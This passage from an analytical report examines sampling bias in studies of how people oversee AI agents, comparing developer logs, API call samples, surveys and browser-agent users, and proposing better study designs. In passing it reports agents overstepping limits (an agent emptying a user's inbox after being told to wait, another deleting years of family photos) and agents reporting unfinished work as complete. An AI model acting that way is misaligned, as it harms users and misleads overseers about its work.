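Users and overseers only partly overlap. A nurse who checks an agent's insurance requests oversees it, though she may never give it a task. A customer who talks to a company's support agent uses it, but she can only complain or give up if it makes a mistake. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 40 percent of the deployed agents mainly served customers outside the company.

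Counting deployments also differs from counting actions. An agent that processes invoices is one deployment, but it may take 50,000 actions overnight. An employer deciding how to train overseers needs data about people, while an insurer trying to predict losses would learn more from a sample of actions, especially one that gave more weight to actions that can do serious harm.

All the main samples of overseers have some selection bias, meaning that the people or cases studied differ from those the researcher wants to know about because of how they got into the study.

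### Five samples

| Sample | Who is missing | Which way the bias probably runs (guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who publish their session logs (Baumann and colleagues) | People working on private code, users who would never publish a session | Too many corrections |
| One company's customers (Anthropic) | Users of other companies' models, people who review the output later | Overseers seem better able to check the work than most are |
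| Reviewers on public projects with over 100 stars (Yu and colleagues) | Reviewers inside companies and on small projects, people with fewer than ten reviews | Approval rises too steeply with experience |
| Practitioners who answered a survey (Pan and colleagues) | The overseers themselves, teams whose agents never reached users | Oversight seems tighter than it is |
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | People guarding their own work | Too few refusals |

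Nobody has measured these biases, and some could have the opposite effect. Baumann and colleagues describe their users as early adopters who may not resemble other users of coding agents. People who install a recording tool and let strangers read their sessions are probably unusually interested in how agents work, so they may correct agents more than most users do. But they may also be working on hobby projects, where they accept work that a developer at a bank would not.

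The reviewers studied are a small, busy minority. Yu and colleagues' full dataset covers 2,494 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests. The 400 with at least ten reviews wrote 68 percent of all the reviews, while the other 2,094 averaged fewer than three each. Reviewers who got tired of bad agent code may well have stopped before their tenth review. If so, those who continued were the ones whose opinion of agents was improving, and approval would rise in the study even if reviewers in general were no more impressed than before. Yu and colleagues also warn that company projects may differ from the public ones they studied, each of which had been starred, or bookmarked, by at least 100 GitHub users.

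Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through a summit on agents, a meetup, an online course and professional networks. For interviews, they started with teams they already knew at large technology companies and then broadened their search, but most of the 20 teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe. The researchers ask readers not to treat the results as "fixed prevalence estimates". Their respondents build agents, so they are likely to describe an approval step as it should work and may not know when staff approve actions without checking them.

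Pooling the five samples would not cancel out their biases, because most of the samples lean towards software. The session logs, the code reviews and the tester study all concern programming.

### Counting calls or counting deployments

Anthropic's API sample contains 998,481 tool calls. Nearly 50 percent came from software engineering, and no other field supplied more than a few percent. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved, which is an upper bound on the true share.

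The sample is large enough to study other fields, since a field with only 2 percent of the traffic would still supply about 20,000 calls. But Anthropic's post reports human involvement by task complexity, not by field, and the 73 percent total can't show whether people are involved more often in software calls or in the rest. The total would be the same if people were involved in 90 percent of software calls and 56 percent of the rest, or the reverse.

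Anthropic also can't tell whether a call came from live use or from a test, and several of the riskiest groups of calls look like security tests. It can't see reviews that happen after the output leaves its systems, so some calls that seem unsupervised may be reviewed later. Its method leaves out any group of similar calls that comes from too few customers, so an unusual agent at a single hospital might not appear in the results, even if its mistakes could do more harm than most.

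Anthropic sampled individual calls because it had no reliable way to link them into sessions. This choice greatly affects the results. If one company's unsupervised agent makes 1,000 calls and ten other companies' supervised agents make 10 calls each, only about 9% of the calls are supervised, even though ten of the eleven companies supervise their agents.

share of calls with a supervisor: 100 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 9%

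share of deployments with a supervisor: 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 91%

Both figures are correct. A newspaper could cite the same data to report either that people oversee very little of what agents do or that nearly every company supervises its agent.

Anthropic points out that sampling by call overrepresents deployments that make many calls in a row, such as software agents that edit files repeatedly. If software jobs averaged 20 calls and other jobs averaged five, software could account for half of the calls but only a fifth of the jobs.

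The effect can be just as large in real data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of tokens that people generated with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. Among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced 26.8 percent of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3 percent of all the engineers' tokens combined, because many engineers didn't use Codex at all, while those who did generated far more tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9 and 17.6 percent. A researcher who picks tokens at random will mostly be studying the heaviest users.

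### Reweighting a sample

Researchers can sometimes correct a lopsided sample by reweighting each group to match its share of the population. Suppose software users intervene in 5 percent of turns and everyone else in 15 percent, and software users account for 80 percent of turns in the sample but only 40 percent in the population.

sample: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

population: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%

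The unadjusted figure is more than a third too low. Reweighting corrects it exactly in this example because the researcher knows each group's share of the population and the sampled users behave like everyone else in their group, but in practice researchers can rarely count on either condition.

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. Suppose clinicians account for a tenth of all turns, the sample contains none of them, and the 11 percent is right for everybody else. Everybody else then contributes 9.9 percentage points to the true rate, and clinicians could add anywhere from 0 to 10 more. Without any information about clinicians, the researcher can say only that the true rate lies between 9.9 and 19.9 percent.

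Reweighting can also make an estimate worse. An accountant who runs Claude Code counts as a user from outside software, but she chose a programmer's tool and is probably more likely to intervene than a colleague whose employer told him to use an agent. Suppose that nearly all users outside software are like the colleague and intervene in only 4 percent of turns. The true rate is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 4% = 4.4 percent, which is closer to the unadjusted 7 percent than to the reweighted 11 percent.

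Researchers could reduce this problem by also weighting for experience, the stakes of the work and whether the user chose the agent. But they would need this information for both the sample and the population, and session logs seldom record it. Even a perfectly reweighted intervention rate would still leave out silent failures.

### Who uses agents outside software

The AI search company Perplexity makes a web-browsing agent that can send emails, book flights and buy things. A much wider range of people use it than use Claude Code. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied people who used the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. People in digital technology were the largest occupational group, but made up only 28 percent of users. If software users' share in the reweighting example were 28 percent instead of 40, the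 population rate would be 12.2 percent instead of 11.

About 55 percent of requests to the agent were personal, 30 percent professional and 16 percent educational. Coursework and shopping for goods together accounted for 22 percent. Most of these users have no colleague to review the result and no employer who could appoint a reviewer, so only the person who made the request might notice a mistake, such as the wrong date on a flight.

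Enthusiasts are overrepresented even here. The average user in the first group to get the browser, which included subscribers paying $200 a month, made nine times as many requests to the agent as the average user who got it on general release. Part of that gap may be because the first group had 15 weeks to make requests and the last group had three. Either way, the first group would make up a much larger share of a sample of requests than of users.

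Yang and colleagues set out to find who uses the agent, how intensively and for what. How often people stop it is a separate question, which a count of refusals might not answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, found that Comet acted on its own once a user had started it, whereas ChatGPT's agent had approval steps for sensitive operations. Comet's users had fewer chances to refuse, so they would refuse less often than ChatGPT's even if they were equally unhappy with the results.

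The mix of users is also changing quickly. Johnston and colleagues report that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, growing fastest among non-developers. Still, only 17.3 percent of business users who were active on either ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks used Codex, compared with fewer than 1 percent of people on personal accounts. A sample that matched the population in January may have had too many programmers by June.

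Some of the heaviest users oversee several agents at once. In one week in June, about two-thirds of Codex's business users never had two agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7 percent kept to one at a time, and 28.6 percent had five or more running at some point. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI isn't typical, since its staff know the models well, face no limits on use and get a lot of help from one another. But if people at other companies start running as many agents, interruption rates from people watching one agent will be a poor guide to how they oversee them, because someone with five agents running can watch at most one of them closely.

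Anthropic's study of expertise gives some reason to think that people outside software can manage an agent about as well as programmers can. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70 percent of Claude Code sessions. After software, the largest groups were business and finance, arts and media, management, and science, and the fastest-growing were management, sales and law. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest groups had a verified success rate within seven percentage points of the software group's. Managers did slightly better than the software group, though Anthropic suspects they may just be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

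This comparison covers people who work outside software but were producing code. A sales manager can run a script her agent writes to see whether it works, much as a developer would, but she can't test an email to a client that way. The study also leaves out agents that run without a person in the session, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity.

Some professions may be missing from studies because of where researchers look for agent users. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimates how far different occupations have adopted agents from configuration files on GitHub. Adoption was higher in better-paid occupations, but lower in those that require at least a master's degree than in those that require a bachelor's. Doctors and lawyers may use agents less, but they may also have no reason to keep an agent's settings on GitHub.

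*How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing studies concentrate on platforms based in the United States and that there is little evidence from Chinese ones. Google reports that people in more than 800 occupations and 150 countries use its AI products, a much wider group than any of the five samples covers. However, its figures cover AI use in general, most of which may not involve agents.

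The evidence from health care and customer service discussed earlier mostly concerns people who edit drafts. For finance, Pan and colleagues heard from people who build agents rather than the bank staff who check the agents' work.

In customer service, employers may also have more influence over how often people step in than the overseers do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company. Its support agents hand cases to staff according to thresholds that the company can adjust when it is short-staffed. If it raises the threshold in a busy week, fewer cases will reach a person even though the agent has not improved. A researcher who compared OpenTable with a better-staffed company could mistake a difference in staffing for a difference between agents.

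Beginners are rare in developers' logs, so researchers have to recruit them. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes sessions in which 31 people new to agents tried tasks with Operator or Manus, two commercial products. The researchers recruited them through social media and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and most already used chatbots often. Office workers who have never wanted to use AI but find an agent in their software would be unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

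### Can developers stand in for everyone else?

Developers were among the first people to work with agents every day, and their work leaves records that few other jobs match. Researchers can see what a developer asked for, what the agent did, what the developer changed and what ended up in the project. Excluding developers because they are unusual would discard most of what researchers know about overseeing agents.

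Many of the failures in those records also have little to do with code. An agent can break a stated rule or report unfinished work as complete in any job. Summer Yue's agent, for example, began emptying her email inbox after she had told it to wait. Research on older kinds of automation shows that lapses of attention aren't limited to programmers either.

If developers, who can read, test and undo an agent's work, still miss many of its mistakes, people who can do none of those things would plausibly miss more. This is not certain, because the conditions differ in other ways too. The people in Yan's simulation, who came from outside the software industry, did better than Anthropic's testers, though on an easier task. A clerk who gets a clear question about a payment may do better than a programmer faced with an obscure command.

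These same advantages may make developers unrepresentative of other overseers. Anthropic suggests that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than checking software. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to move from approving actions to monitoring the agent, or may make that shift differently.

People at home often have no easy way to undo an agent's action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. Developers can usually recover a lost file from the project's version history, but few people keep such a history for their photos.

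Office workers may have trouble noticing an agent's mistakes. In a spreadsheet, the agent's choices end up in cells that look like the user's own work, according to *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026). A wrong formula still produces a number, and most spreadsheets don't have tests. The researchers built an agent that splits its work into steps the user can inspect and change along the way. They conclude that meaningful oversight of this work depends on users taking part in decisions as they come up, and that better tools for reviewing the finished result won't be enough.

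Developers can let an agent continue and see what happens because most of its changes are reversible. People who can't undo an agent's action have to object before the agent takes it. The shift from approving actions to monitoring them that Anthropic found among experienced Claude Code users may therefore depend partly on being able to undo changes. If so, it would be a mistake to recommend the same shift to people whose agents do things that are hard to undo, such as paying suppliers.

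Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed run voice agents that must respond at conversational speed. A supervisor could take over a call but couldn't approve each sentence without causing long silences.

Developers' records are still a good source of failures to look for in other jobs. The rates in those records apply much less well to other jobs, because they depend on how easily the overseer can see a mistake, how much she would lose by missing it and whether she can undo it.

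### Studies that would answer the question

To test whether developers' advantages explain their behaviour, a company could randomly choose some developers to work without test results or an undo feature on low-stakes projects. It could plant the same errors in everyone's work and compare how often the two groups intervened and how many errors they caught. Little difference between the groups would give better grounds for generalising from developers, while a large difference would at least show which advantage mattered most.

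A wider study would recruit overseers from several occupations and plant errors in the work they normally check, such as a wrong sum in an invoice or a missing allergy in a patient's record. Researchers would have to make the errors equally hard to spot across occupations, which is difficult when no one person is an expert in all the fields.

Neither experiment would show how many people oversee agents or what they are like. A probability survey could, because it draws people at random from a list that covers the whole population. It would need to be large, because if 2 percent of workers oversaw an agent, the survey would have to reach 50,000 to find 1,000 overseers. It also couldn't measure the mistakes overseers miss, since people can't report what they didn't notice.

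Another problem with cheaper online surveys is that agents can fill them in. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents on a questionnaire. With a minimal instruction, Perplexity's agent completed it in all ten attempts. The researchers could detect this agent because it pasted its answers into the form, though a later version might not. People who use agents are presumably the most likely to have one fill in a questionnaire, so the problem would be worst in surveys of agent users.

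Researchers could avoid relying on people's answers by linking a provider's records to information about workers and their employers. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) did this for ChatGPT's business customers in *How Organizations Use AI*, combining account records with workers' roles, types of task and the finances of listed companies. One of their samples covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. They found that the American listed companies that had adopted ChatGPT tended to be larger and to spend more on research, which suggests that figures from early adopters may not apply to small firms. The study covers chat rather than agents, but a provider could add approvals, refusals and halts to a similar dataset. That dataset would still cover only the provider's own customers and the oversight that takes place inside its product.

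To include reviews that happen elsewhere, researchers would need to visit the companies. They could draw deployments at random, take a fixed number of actions from each, and have an expert check both the work and the overseer's decision. If they also recorded each deployment's total actions, they could calculate results per deployment and per action, which in the earlier example would give both the 91 percent and the 9 percent.

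It isn't yet clear what list researchers would draw the deployments from. *How are AI agents used?* tracks 177,000 published tools that agents can connect to, and argues that monitoring them can show where agent use is concentrating. Such a catalogue could help researchers find types of deployment they had overlooked, but a tool's popularity doesn't show whether anyone supervises the agents that use it.

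Privacy limits all of these study designs, because session logs may contain passwords, customers' details or patients' records. Baumann and colleagues could read whole sessions because the developers had made them public, whereas Anthropic's researchers can't inspect the conversations behind their statistics and have to trust a model's labels. Leaving small groups out of the results protects the people in them, but it also hides rare kinds of overseer, which these studies already tend to miss. Employers can also use approval logs to see how carefully each employee works, and staff who know this may refuse a few requests just to look careful.

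Commercial secrecy is probably harder to overcome. Pan and colleagues describe access to agents in production as a major bottleneck. Company policy determined which teams could talk to them, and they anonymised all 20 of their case studies. If researchers drew 200 deployments at random and only 40 companies agreed to take part, they would again be studying volunteers. The companies whose overseers miss the most would have the best reasons to refuse. A regulator could make participation compulsory and publish only the totals.
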